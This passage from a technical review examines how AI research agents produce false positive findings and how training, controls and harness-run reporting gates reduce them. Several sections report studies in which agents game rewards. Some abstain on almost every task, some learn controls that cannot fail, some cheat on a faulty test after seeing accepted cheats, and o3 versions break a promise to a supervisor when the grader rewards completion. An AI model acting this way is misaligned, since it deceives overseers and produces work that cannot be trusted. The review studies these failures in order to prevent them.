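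Liu's false positive rates do not show that newer models are worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, because a false positive rate depends on the instructions and task as well as the model. Rewolinski and colleagues asked the agent a specific question and told it to respect statistical significance, while Liu asked it to search among eight candidates and initially set no standard.

### What a convincing report is worth

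Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why this rate matters so much. They measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing result if the claim is true) / P(convincing result if the claim is false)

The numerator of the fraction is the power, which cannot exceed 1, and the denominator is the false positive rate, which tests on data without signal measure. Once power is high, the evidence can become much stronger only if the false positive rate falls.

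In the running example, a system has 50 "effective options", so its output looks convincing 1 time in 50 when the claim is false. With a power of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.02, or 45. If 10% of the claims under study are true, a convincing result raises the probability that a claim is true to about 83%.

Suppose the researcher makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best. If the claim is false, the probability that at least one attempt looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7, and the probability that the claim is true is about 23%. This calculation keeps the power at 0.9. A real effect would also have 20 chances to look convincing, but even a power of 1 would raise the ratio only to 3.0.

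A reader who sees only the best result may still find it impressive. If the reader assumes it is one of a million equally likely outputs, the ratio appears to be 900,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the apparent and actual strength of the evidence "phantom evidence" and measure it on a logarithmic scale.

The example also shows why a control must include the selection step. A user who keeps the best of 20 reports but runs the agent only once on each shuffled dataset would measure a false positive rate of 2% and conclude that the ratio is 45. The correct control runs the agent 20 times on each shuffled dataset, picks the best report by the same rule, and counts the datasets for which that report is convincing. Twenty shuffled datasets would take 400 runs, or about $670 at Miao and colleagues' price. The measured rate may well be lower than 33%, because attempts on the same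 dataset share its chance patterns and are not independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the effective number of attempts has no unique value, which is a good reason to measure the rate directly.

The same calculation applies to Liu's results. Without the 5% rule, the likelihood ratio for a positive report is about 2.2 for Opus 5.5 (74/34), 3.5 for Sol, 1.9 for Terra and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B, compared with about 7 for the conventional test. With the rule, the ratio for Opus 5.5 rises to about 15. That figure is rough because it rests on a few false positives, but each positive report is clearly stronger evidence, even though the agent finds fewer real predictors.

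Better writing, better graphics or a second model that grades only the finished report cannot raise the likelihood ratio, because nothing done to a result after the data are recorded adds information about the world. Kamitani and Shirakawa's example of images reconstructed from brain scans shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of test. In their illustrative figures, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so realism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the test is to identify the picture the person saw among 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90.

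### Whether agents run controls themselves

An agent could repeat its analysis on shuffled data before reporting a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, says that studies by such agents often have no explicit null and that few agents check for confounding.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, put numbers on this. They gave four agent harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, 40 open-ended tasks based on published studies in ten scientific fields. A language model, GLM-5.1, then graded each claimed discovery. Up to 15 of the 100 points were for control testing, and only for tests that the agent had actually run:

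- comparing the explanation with a simple baseline (3 points)
- running a control without signal, such as random labels (3 points)
- testing a competing explanation (4 points)
- checking for confounding or artefacts (2 points)
- confirming the result with a different method (3 points)

The agents earned 11–16% of these points, compared with 78–81% of the points for a traceable chain from data to claim. In one task, the data contained extreme spikes that looked like a new physical effect but could have come from how a program filled in missing values between measurements. Comparing several ways of filling in those values would have helped settle the question.

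These scores probably understate what the best current agents can do. All four harnesses used the same mid-range model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off, and ran each task once. Yang and colleagues did not compare the grader with human experts. Their prompts are not public, so it is unclear how much the instructions encouraged controls. The published scores combine the five items, so they do not show how often an agent ran a no-signal control.

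*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on stronger models. It tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 problems to investigate through their own experiments, mostly on simulators. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted new measurements almost as accurately as the human solutions did (47.4% against 48.8%). But their explanations supported only 42.4% and 29.4% of the insights that experts had listed, compared with 69.7% for the human solutions.

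Experts who read some of the experiment logs found well-designed controls. In one case, GPT-6 Astra was testing a simulator of the brain's response to sound. The model made two 40-second sounds that were identical for the first 25 seconds and different afterwards. The simulated responses should have been the same for those 25 seconds, but in the first 10 seconds they differed by about 40% of a typical response's size. The simulator was therefore using later sound to calculate earlier responses, which a real brain cannot do. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they test whether a day's pollution is associated with deaths on the day before.

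The logs also show cases where an agent did not run a control it should have. Fable 5.1 recognised that a result about a fusion reactor might be an artefact of a minimum value set in the simulation, but it did not lower that value to check. In another task, it drew its own test pictures, rated their properties, and used those ratings to predict a simulated brain's responses. It noted that its drawings had built in some of the relationships between the properties, but it had no independent ratings to check the result against. Geng and colleagues give examples of good and bad practice without counting them, so how often these models run controls remains unknown.

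Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on *DISCERN* and found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Some agents recognised a limitation but left it out of their conclusions. Across all models, agents earned full marks in 60.8% of the evaluations of data preparation, but in only 34.2% of those that also required them to analyse the data and judge how far to trust the result.

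## Training agents to run controls

Training has made agents better at choosing statistical tests and carrying out checks that a task prescribes, but it is unclear whether training can also make them run negative controls without being asked. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rewarded an agent for running a shuffled-data baseline or adding decoys. The closest evidence comes from agents that learned to report accurate p-values, complete diagnostic checks or replicate a result before accepting it.

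The strongest models can already design a good control. In one of Geng and colleagues' logs, an agent studying a simulated circuit of four nerve cells tested whether extra inhibition acted through a cell's conductance or only through its voltage. It increased the inhibition and strengthened an excitatory connection to compensate, which kept the starting voltage the same to within 0.0001 millivolts. Any remaining effect could not come from a difference in that voltage. Training for models like this would mainly have to make them run such controls routinely.

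### What instructions achieve

One sentence in a prompt can greatly change an agent's behaviour, but it often increases other errors. With Liu's 5% rule, agents reported fewer false positives but missed more real predictors. When told that it could stop, Peng and colleagues' top-ranked agent also stopped more often in cases where it should have continued.

Naming a problem in the prompt may not be enough when the problem is hard to detect. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 medical databases, each with 54,000 participants and 2,941 anonymous proteins. In 19 of them, two to six proteins caused heart disease. Other proteins only seemed to, for instance because body weight raised both the protein level and the severity of the disease. The agents' instructions listed five ways a protein could be misleading, including confounding and measurement artefacts.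 The best two of nine agents, based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found 64% of the causal proteins on average, but none of the nine reliably identified the misleading ones. Every agent received the list, so the experiment does not show how much it helped.

A checklist or a skill file (a written procedure that the harness adds to the prompt) is a longer instruction of the same kind. The Fisher-R1 experiments tested a similar approach, giving a model relevant documentation, and compared it with training.

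### Fisher-R1: a reward for accurate p-values

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to test hypotheses. They first generated 8,642 synthetic tasks that cover 27 statistical methods. For each task, a script creates a dataset with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one. It then runs the appropriate test and saves the p-value and the decision as a hidden answer key. In one task, the agent has to decide whether two groups of web servers respond equally fast. The response times are heavily skewed, so a rank-based test is appropriate. It gives a p-value of 0.018, whereas an ordinary t-test gives 0.071 and misses the difference.

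Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 4,611 worked solutions by following a fixed routine: look at the data, examine them in more detail, check the assumptions of the likely test, run the analysis and draw a conclusion. The researchers kept the 3,851 solutions that matched the answer key and trained the model to imitate them. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task eight times, and training raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

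An attempt without working code or a readable answer scored zero. For the others, the reward was

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × d

where z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here p is the agent's p-value, p* is the one in the answer key, and d is 1 if the agent correctly rejects or keeps the null hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so z converts a p-value into the matching number of standard errors. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and z is capped at 5. The conversion matters because p-values bunch up near zero. The p-values 0.1 and 0.0000000001 are about as far apart as 0.5 and 0.6, but the difference in evidence is far larger.

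This reward depends much more on accurate calculation than on the final decision. In the server task, an agent that used the t-test would report the wrong p-value and the wrong conclusion, yet still earn 0.52 out of 1. An agent that reported 0.04 when the correct p-value was 0.06 would wrongly claim a significant result and still earn 0.76. The key also records the test's result in that sample, not whether an effect exists, so at a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the keys for tasks with no effect should be false positives.

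The researchers then tested the models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. The strict measure requires the right decision and a p-value within 0.5 of the answer key's on the z scale. The table shows the average success rate for a single attempt.

| Model | Easy tasks, right decision | Easy tasks, strict | Hard tasks, right decision | Hard tasks, strict |
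|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Original 14B model | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Original 14B model with documentation | 84.1% | 46.6% | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| 14B model trained on an existing set of statistics questions | 75.4% | 38.9% | 55.3% | 27.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The documentation described the three most relevant functions in the statistical language R. On hard tasks, it raised the 14B model's strict score by more than half as much as Fisher-R1's training did. On easy tasks, training helped far more, and the documentation lowered the 7B model's strict score from 36.3% to 32.3%. Fisher-R1-14B roughly matched GPT-5.4 on the strict measure, although GPT-5.4 made the right decision more often on easy tasks. OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Even after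 training, two thirds of attempts at hard tasks failed the strict test.

The full gain required both stages of training. The 7B model's strict scores began at 36.3% on easy tasks and 13.2% on hard ones. Imitation alone changed them to 30.2% and 14.3%, reinforcement learning alone to 44.4% and 25.2%, and the two together to 65.7% and 30.6%. Imitating a careful routine therefore did little to improve the accuracy of a single attempt, but it gave reinforcement learning a much better starting point.

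Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more tasks. Miao, Mu and colleagues examined one attempt at each P-Bench task by the 7B model before and after training. Operational failures fell from 185 of 425 attempts to 36. Among the remaining attempts, the strict success rate was 52% before training (124 of 240) and 54% after it (212 of 389). This comparison probably understates the improvement, because the additional tasks the trained model finished were likely harder. The model also chose the wrong method in 29 tasks after training, compared with 50 before. On the 55 tasks that needed a rank correlation, successes rose from 7 to 42.

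Fisher-R1 addresses only some of the errors that agents make on data without signal. Most of the false positives that Rewolinski and colleagues found came from misreading p-values or relying on the best of several tests. Fisher-R1's reward lightly penalises the first error, but it does not depend on whether the agent runs a control. The second error is harder to study in P-Bench because each task states a single hypothesis. Neither the training nor the benchmark covers correction for multiple tests.

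### SciDisco: credit for each step

*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, a system that rewards an agent for the steps of an analysis as well as its conclusion. SciDisco turns public datasets into 1,686 training tasks, each with a hidden graph of the steps the analysis should include and the order in which they can happen. The agent sees only the hypothesis, the data and the output of its own code.

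In one task, the agent tests whether cases of flu-like illness in one age group help predict the total number of cases a week later. The graph has ten steps, followed by a final submission. The first four steps prepare the data and fit a model. The other six check whether the series is stable over time, whether the model's errors are correlated, whether their size varies over time, how uncertain the estimate is, whether the fitting procedure converged, and whether other methods give the same answer.

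If a graph has N steps, the agent earns 1/(N + 1) for each accepted step and the same for an accepted submission. The flu task has ten steps, so each is worth 1/11, and the six checks together make up 6/11 of the reward. A program accepts a step only if the agent's code has produced the necessary evidence. The agent earns nothing for printing a plausible number, repeating a step, skipping ahead or combining several steps in one turn.

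The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 5,620 verified analyses, then used reinforcement learning. On DataSciBench, a set of data-science tasks, the original model had a success rate of 32.4%, and imitation raised it to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each attempt as a whole raised it to 49.5%, while rewarding individual turns raised it to 56.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher, at 67.6%. On DiscoveryBench, where agents form hypotheses from scientific data, the trained model scored 35.2%, up from 20.0% and the best in the comparison. On a benchmark of business data, it scored 17.8%, compared with 38.9% for a smaller specialised model.

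These results suggest that an agent learns more when it gets credit for a check as soon as it runs the check. But none of the three benchmarks measures how often an agent runs checks without being asked, or how often it reports an effect in data that contains none.

The flu task also shows how an agent can earn credit for a check without acting on the result. In an example run, the agent tested whether the size of the model's errors varied over time and found overwhelming evidence that it did (p ≈ 10⁻²⁶⁶). Such variation can make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The agent received credit for the test and in the next turn reported a confidence interval of 5.25 to 5.41. In a later step, three other methods supported the same conclusion, so it may well be sound. However, the graph has no step for fixing a problem that a diagnostic reveals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted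 steps are only a proxy for scientific quality.

### Compulsory replication in a simulated laboratory

A replication is a stronger check than a diagnostic test because it uses new data. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model in simulated laboratories where replication is required. The agent receives a claim about a treatment, the original data, a log of quality problems and a budget. It analyses the data and decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to report insufficient evidence. It then runs a replication and decides again.

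The correct answer is "insufficient evidence" when the design leaves unclear which measurements to exclude or what the independent unit is (for example, an animal or a whole cage). The agent receives a reward of 1 if it uses the right unit and exclusions, follows the laboratory's decision rule, stays within budget, and takes every number from the brief or a tool's output, and 0 otherwise.

Training on 384 of these tasks raised the success rate on 30 others from 0.221 to 0.721. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a commercial model, reached 0.446 under the same token limits. Lorup did only one training run, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

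The skill did not transfer well. On a related task, deciding whether a new measuring method can replace an established one, the success rate was 0.141 before training and 0.125 after it. A second run that included this task in training reached 0.328. On a broader benchmark of laboratory data analysis, the first run raised the score from 0.501 to 0.605, mainly because the model finished more of its answers. On the questions it answered both times, its accuracy was 0.645 before training and 0.642 after. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.849 on this benchmark with a larger token budget.

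The benchmark also includes seven items with real data. The original model solved six of them and the trained model solved four. Before the run, Lorup had registered several guards against such losses. The guard for these items allowed a drop of at most one, so the trained model failed it. With only seven items, the drop could be due to chance.

Another experiment by Lorup shows how training can teach an agent to skip a step. Lorup trained the model mainly on its own successful attempts at a range of tasks. Some tasks required the agent to estimate a joint causal effect, ideally by intervening in the system. An estimate from observational data alone fell within the accepted margin 7–16% of the time, so some attempts succeeded without an intervention. After training, the model answered 19 of 24 such questions without intervening, up from 5 of 23, while its success rate in this family of tasks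 hardly changed. Where success is rare, Lorup recommends keeping a successful attempt for training only if the agent ran the relevant experiment.

### Tasks in which a control changes the answer

An agent can learn the value of controls only from tasks where a control can change the conclusion. Some training datasets should contain a planted effect, some should contain no signal, and some should contain an association due only to confounding or a batch effect. All three kinds should include datasets that give an impressive first result. If a low p-value always meant a real effect, the agent could get every answer right without running any controls.

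DrugTargetWorld comes close to this design. It is meant for training as well as testing, but so far it has been used only to test existing models. Its scoring rewards justified doubt. When the data cannot show which of two proteins causes the disease, the agent earns 25 points for naming the right one after testing it in a simulated experiment, up to 17.5 for saying the question is unresolved, and none for an unsupported choice.

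However, only one of the 20 databases has no causal protein, which is too few to estimate how often an agent reports an effect that does not exist. The instructions also say that a small number of proteins drive the disease, which is false for that database. Training tasks should not imply that there is an effect to find.

### Scoring an agent that never finds anything

The simplest scoring rule gives one point for each correct conclusion. If a third of the datasets have a planted effect, a third have no signal and a third are confounded, an agent that always reports "nothing found" without opening the data has an expected score of 0.67 per dataset.

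A better score subtracts false reports from true ones:

score = P(report | planted effect) − ½ × P(report | no signal) − ½ × P(report | confounded)

Each term is the probability that the agent reports an effect in that kind of dataset. The table compares the two scores for four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Reports a planted effect | Reports an effect with no signal | Reports a confounded effect | Share correct | Score |
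|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "nothing found" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Always reports an effect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Checks for noise only | 60% | 5% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.275 |
| Checks for noise and confounding | 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.525 |

The agent that never looks at the data beats the one that checks for noise when agents are scored by the share of answers they get right. Under the second score, it gets zero, as does an agent that always reports an effect or guesses at random. The weights could change if false findings do more harm than missed ones, but a heavier penalty for false findings gives an agent that is rarely certain more incentive to report nothing.

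By this score, Liu's 5% rule made one of the agents much worse. Liu's data included no confounded datasets, so the equivalent score is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The rule raised it from 0.40 to 0.42 for Claude Opus 5.5 but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.06 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Agents do learn to abstain when abstaining earns them more reward than attempting the task. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a programming agent received a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests, 0 for code that failed and 0.1 for abstaining, so abstaining was the better choice whenever the chance of passing was below 10%. After training, the agent abstained on 97.5% of tasks and passed 1.5%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 99.9% for search agents trained from scratch with a fixed refusal reward of only 0.05.

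This habit of reporting nothing is hard to reverse, because reinforcement learning of the kind used for Fisher-R1 relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts report nothing, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them. Sol, under the 5% rule, detected 6% of the weak predictors. An agent with that detection rate would miss a planted effect in all eight attempts about 61% of the time (0.94⁸), if the attempts were independent. When Lorup trained the model on successful attempts, the model barely improved on the five kinds of discovery task at which it had never succeeded. Starting with strong effects and weakening them as the agent improves would probably help.

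### How agents can learn empty checks

An agent that gets extra credit whenever its code includes a control may learn to run controls that cannot fail. Suppose that a grader gives one point to every report that contains a significant finding and a passed control, and that the agent chooses its 100 best predictors from 5,000 columns of noise, as in the textbook example, so it always has an impressive result.

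The finding passes about 5% of the time if the agent repeats the selection on each shuffle, and almost every time if it does not. Skipping that step therefore earns about 20 times as much reward. Training reinforces whichever version scores better, even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

A grader could check that each control repeats the selection and uses the same data splits, as Kamitani and Shirakawa require, but it would have to examine the code closely. Another approach is to reward only the conclusion and use pairs of datasets that give the same first result. A sound control shows that this result is false for one dataset in each pair. An agent that runs an empty control reaches the same conclusion for both, so it gains nothing over an agent that runs no control. A third option is to have the harness run the control, so the agent cannot weaken it.

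Agents can also adapt, without further training, to what a grader accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but they worked in teams with an empty shared record.

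Examples of accepted cheating had an even larger effect. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

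Vaid studied only programming problems, but a shared record of analyses could spread empty controls in a similar way if it marked them as passed. Training demonstrations should therefore include cases where a control failed and the analyst withdrew the finding.

Even an agent that runs sound controls during training may do so only because it expects a grader to reward them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this tendency. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read documents saying the reverse. The measure is

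grader gap = P(behaviour | grader wants it, leadership does not) − P(behaviour | leadership wants it, grader does not)

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the two disagree. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

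Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average gap on a question of coding style from 33 to 86 points. The increase was much smaller in Kimi K2.5. The trend in o3 also varied between tests, and models with safety training may behave differently.

If the same tendency applies to data analysis, an agent could run careful controls under evaluation and skip them when it expects nobody to check. Researchers could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of an agent would learn that graders reward controls while users prefer quick answers, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy ran controls much more often than the second, the agent's use of controls would depend on what it had learned about graders' preferences.

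## Making controls a condition of reporting

An agent's habits matter less if the harness runs the controls itself and holds back every claim until it has the results.

### The parts of a gate

A reporting gate of this kind has four steps:

1. The agent submits its whole analysis as one program, which takes a dataset and returns a score for the claim without any manual steps.
2. The harness makes the null datasets, using a rule that it fixed before the agent saw any results.
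3. The harness runs the program on the real data and on every null dataset, with file names that do not reveal which is which.
4. The harness releases the claim only with its rank among the null results, stated as a permutation p-value.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because the null runs must also repeat any search that led to the submitted analysis. The harness can ensure this by starting a fresh agent session on each null dataset, as Rewolinski and colleagues did. It takes less compute to let the agent explore one part of the data and then run its finished program on another part that the agent has never seen.

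In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) gives the agent's code only the exploration data. The harness loads the held-out data, calculates the errors of the agent's model and runs a permutation test, so the agent cannot substitute a weaker test. The agent's code could normally open any file on the machine, even if the agent were told not to, so Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the held-out file does not exist while that code is running. In tests, the code could not read the held-out data even when it had the exact file path.

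The sandbox cannot hide a public dataset that comes with a software library, and the released version of the system does not yet use the sandbox automatically.

Harnesses for biology already restrict agents in similar ways. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that can set parameters within fixed ranges but cannot edit the pipeline's code or change its quality thresholds during a run. The harness also records where each parameter value came from.

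### Hiding the real data in a lineup

The idea of mixing real data with null copies comes from research on how people read graphs. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, named their version the lineup, after the police procedure. A computer draws 19 plots of null data and inserts the plot of the real data at a random position. A viewer who has never seen the real data then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no structure, the viewer picks their plot 1 time in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

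Buja and colleagues treat the viewer as a black box that takes in plots and outputs discoveries, and they calibrate it as a whole, so nobody has to specify in advance which pattern the viewer should look for. This suits AI agents, because nobody can list everything an agent might report. A harness could give an agent 20 datasets and ask which one contains the effect.

A viewer can take the test only once, because the real plot will be familiar the second time. Using a fresh agent session avoids this problem unless the model was trained on the dataset.

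Using several viewers can make the p-value smaller. If three of five viewers pick the real plot, the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.001. But the formula assumes that the viewers choose independently, and five sessions of the same model probably don't choose independently. If the real plot looks odd by chance, all five sessions may pick it for the same reason, and the true p-value is still close to 0.05.

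Real data can also stand out from null copies because shuffling every column has made the copies implausible. The copies should therefore keep everything except the relationship being tested.

Buja and colleagues also describe a training exercise, the Rorschach, in which the viewer sees null plots and an administrator counts the false discoveries. They advise leaving the viewer unsure whether the real plot is included, because people behave differently when they know there is nothing to find. The same precaution makes sense for AI agents that may recognise a test.

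### A gate for a motif claim

Suppose an agent is analyzing 2,000 DNA regions where a protein binds, each 200 bases long, to report which of 800 known motifs are enriched there. It explores 1,000 of the regions and submits a program that scores each motif by comparing any foreground with any background. The harness keeps the other 1,000 regions for the gate.

The harness first draws 1,000 background sequences from real DNA of the same type, matched for length and GC content. It stops if the two sets still differ clearly in their letter pairs. It then runs these checks:

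| Check | What the harness makes | Extra runs | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled sequences | Datasets with the foreground and background labels shuffled | 199 | At most 9 have a top score as high as the motif's |
| Dinucleotide shuffles | Datasets with the letters rearranged within every sequence of both sets | 199 | At most 9 have a top score as high as the motif's |
| Decoy motifs | One unmarked decoy for each real motif | 0 | (decoys passing + 1)/(real motifs passing) is at most 10% |
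| Planted motif | Relabelled datasets with a known motif inserted into 8% of the foreground | 20 | The program finds it in at least 14 |

Taking the top score from each null dataset corrects for testing 800 motifs. The limit of 9 corresponds to a p-value of (9 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.05. A motif has to pass both null comparisons, so the second cannot raise the false positive rate.

The two kinds of null dataset catch different errors. In the earlier example with random letters, GGGCGG appeared in about 247 foreground sequences and 25 background sequences because the foreground was richer in G and C. If the harness had skipped the matching step, relabelling would not have exposed the error. Relabelling mixes the two sets, so the word would appear in about 136 sequences in each, and the real result would be stronger than all 199 relabelled results. Shuffling the letters within each sequence keeps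 the foreground rich in G and C, so the shuffled datasets would again give about 247 and 25, and the claim would probably fail. Relabelling is still necessary because it preserves the repeats and uneven composition of real DNA, which shuffling destroys.

The decoys test for a bias that both comparisons can miss. If the foreground contains short GC-rich stretches, shuffling spreads their letters over the whole sequence, but a GC-rich decoy matches the original stretches about as well as a real motif does. A list with fewer than ten real motifs can't meet the 10% limit even if no decoys pass. In that case, the harness could require that no decoy passes. This check is useful for warning of bias, but it doesn't estimate the error rate.

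If 10% of background sequences contain the motif by chance and it is planted in 8% of foreground sequences, a sound program has about an 80% chance of detecting it after correction for 800 motifs. Planting it in only 5% lowers that chance to about 22%. A program with an 80% detection rate finds the motif in at least 14 of 20 datasets about 91% of the time, while a program with a 50% rate does so about 6% of the time.

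The gate needs 419 runs, including the one on the real data. At two minutes each, they take 14 hours of processor time, or less than half an hour on 32 processors. If the harness had to start a new agent session for every run, they would cost about $700 at the $1.68 per session that Miao and colleagues paid. Using only 19 null datasets of each kind would cut that to about $100, but the result on the real data would then have to beat the result on every null dataset.

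### A working gate for brain imaging

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built and tested a gate for claims about brain scans. A language model turns the research question into a plan that names the outcome, the groups, the expected direction, the adjustments, the datasets and the pass thresholds. Before reading any outcome data, the harness computes a hash of the plan, a code that changes if anyone edits it. Ordinary software then runs the analysis and checks five things:

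- whether the result survives correction for every test the agent tried
- whether the groups differ in a measured site or scanner variable that the analysis leaves out
- whether the study could detect a modest effect
- whether at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree
- whether the effect appears again in separate data

The harness compares three counts of the tests: the number the agent declared, the number in its log and the number of features it fitted. It uses the largest, so an agent gains nothing by declaring too few.

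The researchers tested the gate on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as patients and healthy people scanned mostly at different sites. The strictest of three standards accepted none of them, and the other two accepted at most 3%. Four alternative methods, including a panel of language models, accepted 23–38%. Language models accepted most of the claims with site differences even though their input showed how strongly site and group were linked.

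This comparison favours CONFIRM because the flaws break the same rules that its checks enforce. A fairer test used claims that the scientific literature does or does not support. The strictest standard accepted 2 of 19 unsupported claims, compared with 4 for a single language model acting as judge, and both accepted 41% of the 51 supported ones. The advantage is modest, and the numbers are too small to be sure of it.

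The strictest standard withheld 59% of the supported claims, and 87% of the withheld claims had failed to replicate in the second dataset. The published findings may be weak, or the second dataset may have been too small to show them. CONFIRM can detect only confounders that someone recorded.

When a claim fails, the agent learns which check it failed and may revise the analysis but not the question. In one case, the harness withheld a claim that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles are larger in older people, because younger and older participants' scans had been processed with different versions of the image software. The agent added the software version to the analysis, and the claim then passed, including on new data.

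Each revision counts as another test. When the agent received more specific feedback, only 17% of the revised analyses that were tested on new data held up, compared with 7–9% when the feedback was less specific. A harness should therefore label a revised claim as exploratory until new data confirm it.

### Adding up evidence for one claim

If a gate gives one p-value per claim, an agent that can run another test whenever the last one fails will eventually get a p-value below 0.05. An e-value solves this problem. It is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect, and it works like the payout on a fair $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If there is no effect, the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20.

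The analyst multiplies the e-values from successive tests, which amounts to betting the winnings again, and may stop at any time. The claim passes at an error rate of 5% if the product reaches 1/0.05, or 20. One way to convert a p-value into an e-value is

e = 0.5/√p

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two independent tests with p = 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25, which is above the threshold of 20. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach that threshold. A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, which halves the combined e-value.

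Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this method in POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper. It works as follows:

1. One agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis to test. It sees the names and descriptions of the datasets but not the data.
2. A language model checks whether the test is relevant to the hypothesis.
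3. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. The system accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches the bar. Otherwise it tries another test until it reaches a fixed limit.

In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The allowed error rate was 10%, so the evidence had to reach 10. The published totals imply that the first test found nothing and reduced the evidence to 0.5. A second test, with p = 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third test apparently found nothing and halved it again, and a fourth, with p = 0.00047, raised it to about 31.

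The researchers measured POPPER's false positive rate on data with shuffled columns and its power on hypotheses that earlier research supports. They used DiscoveryBench, a set of published findings from several fields, and two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The table gives the false positive rate first and the power second. The target false positive rate was 10%.

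| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 64% | 8% / 58% | 9% / 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% / 61% | 34% / 90% | 30% / 72% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31% / 74% | 26% / 80% | 17% / 65% |
| General-purpose agent (ReAct) | 8% / 38% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tried the interleukin-2 task had similar error rates and power, but POPPER was almost ten times as fast.

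The mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents meet its conditions. Each test must follow from the main hypothesis, which is why removing the relevance check did so much damage. Each p-value must also be valid given the earlier results. If two tests use the same patients, a chance pattern can appear in both, and multiplying the e-values counts it twice.

The false positive rate also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model by the standards of the time, it was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 task. Huang and colleagues examined 128 failures and found that misread p-values were the most common cause, at 36%. Because the test data had shuffled columns, the measured rates do not include false positives due to confounding.

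### Error budgets over many claims

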